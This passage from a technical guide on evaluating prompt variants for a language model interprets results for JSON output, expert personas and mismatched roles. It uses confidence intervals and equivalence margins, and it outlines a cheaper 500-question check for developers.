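| Verdict | Equivalent within 2 points | An effect | Too little evidence |

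For JSON, the five differences have a standard deviation of 0.93 points, so the standard error is $0.93/\sqrt{5} = 0.42$ points. With five estimates, the 95% interval extends 2.78 standard errors either side of the mean, and the 90% interval extends 2.13.

**JSON has an effect.** The 95% interval for the effect excludes zero, and the p-value of 0.0014 is below 0.017, the strictest threshold in Holm's correction for three comparisons. The whole interval lies beyond the 2-point margin, so the 3.3-point loss is large enough to matter to this team. Faulty responses could explain at most 0.7 points of it. The JSON and prose conditions required the same content, so the format itself is the likely cause.

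**The expert persona is equivalent to neutral text.** The 90% interval lies entirely between −2 and +2 points, so the team can say that the persona changes accuracy by less than 2 points for this model on questions like these.

**The comparison with mismatched experts is inconclusive.** The average difference is small, at 0.8 points, but the 95% interval includes both zero and gains of more than 2 points. The five differences have a standard deviation of 2.1 points, while random variation in the questions and answers would produce only about 0.8, so most of the spread must come from the wordings. This is probably because some mismatched roles do more harm than others. Adding questions to the same five sets would hardly narrow the interval. Using twenty sets with 250 questions each would take the same number of calls and, if the wordings vary as much as they seem to, would narrow it from ±2.6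 points to about ±1.2. The team would have to register this as a new check because it has already seen the first result.

Real results are often less clear-cut. If the interval runs from −1.5 to −0.3, the loss is real but too small to matter, and the team should report both facts. If it runs from −3.1 to −0.4, there is a loss, but it may or may not exceed the margin.

### A cheaper version

A developer who only wants to know whether a new prompt is safe to use can use 500 questions and three runs: the current prompt, the new prompt, and the current prompt again. These 1,500 calls would cost about $15 at the same price. The order should still be random, and the same rules on token limits, retries and grading apply. Running another 50 questions with a letter-only prompt will show whether the scoring program can detect an obvious drop in accuracy.

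The most useful step is to read every response whose result changed between the two prompts. With 7% of results changing, that means about 35 questions, and reading the responses takes an hour or two. Missing answers, cut-off text and correct answers marked wrong are easy to spot.

With 500 questions and the same rate of change, this version can detect a difference of about 3.3 points between two exact prompts. The smallest equivalence margin it could reliably confirm is about 3.5 points, so a non-significant result can't show that the prompts are equivalent within 2 points. Because it uses only one wording, it can't support a claim about expert personas or JSON in general. Without the neutral, mismatched and prose conditions, the developer won't know whether a change came from the persona's identity or its length, or from JSON syntax or the schema's content. The result applies only to the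 model as the provider served it that day, so the developer should repeat the check after an update.

With 100 questions, the smallest detectable difference rises to more than 7 points. A check this small is still worth running before using a new prompt, because a broken parser or a low token limit can easily lower the score by more than that. However, it is almost useless for detecting small changes in reasoning.
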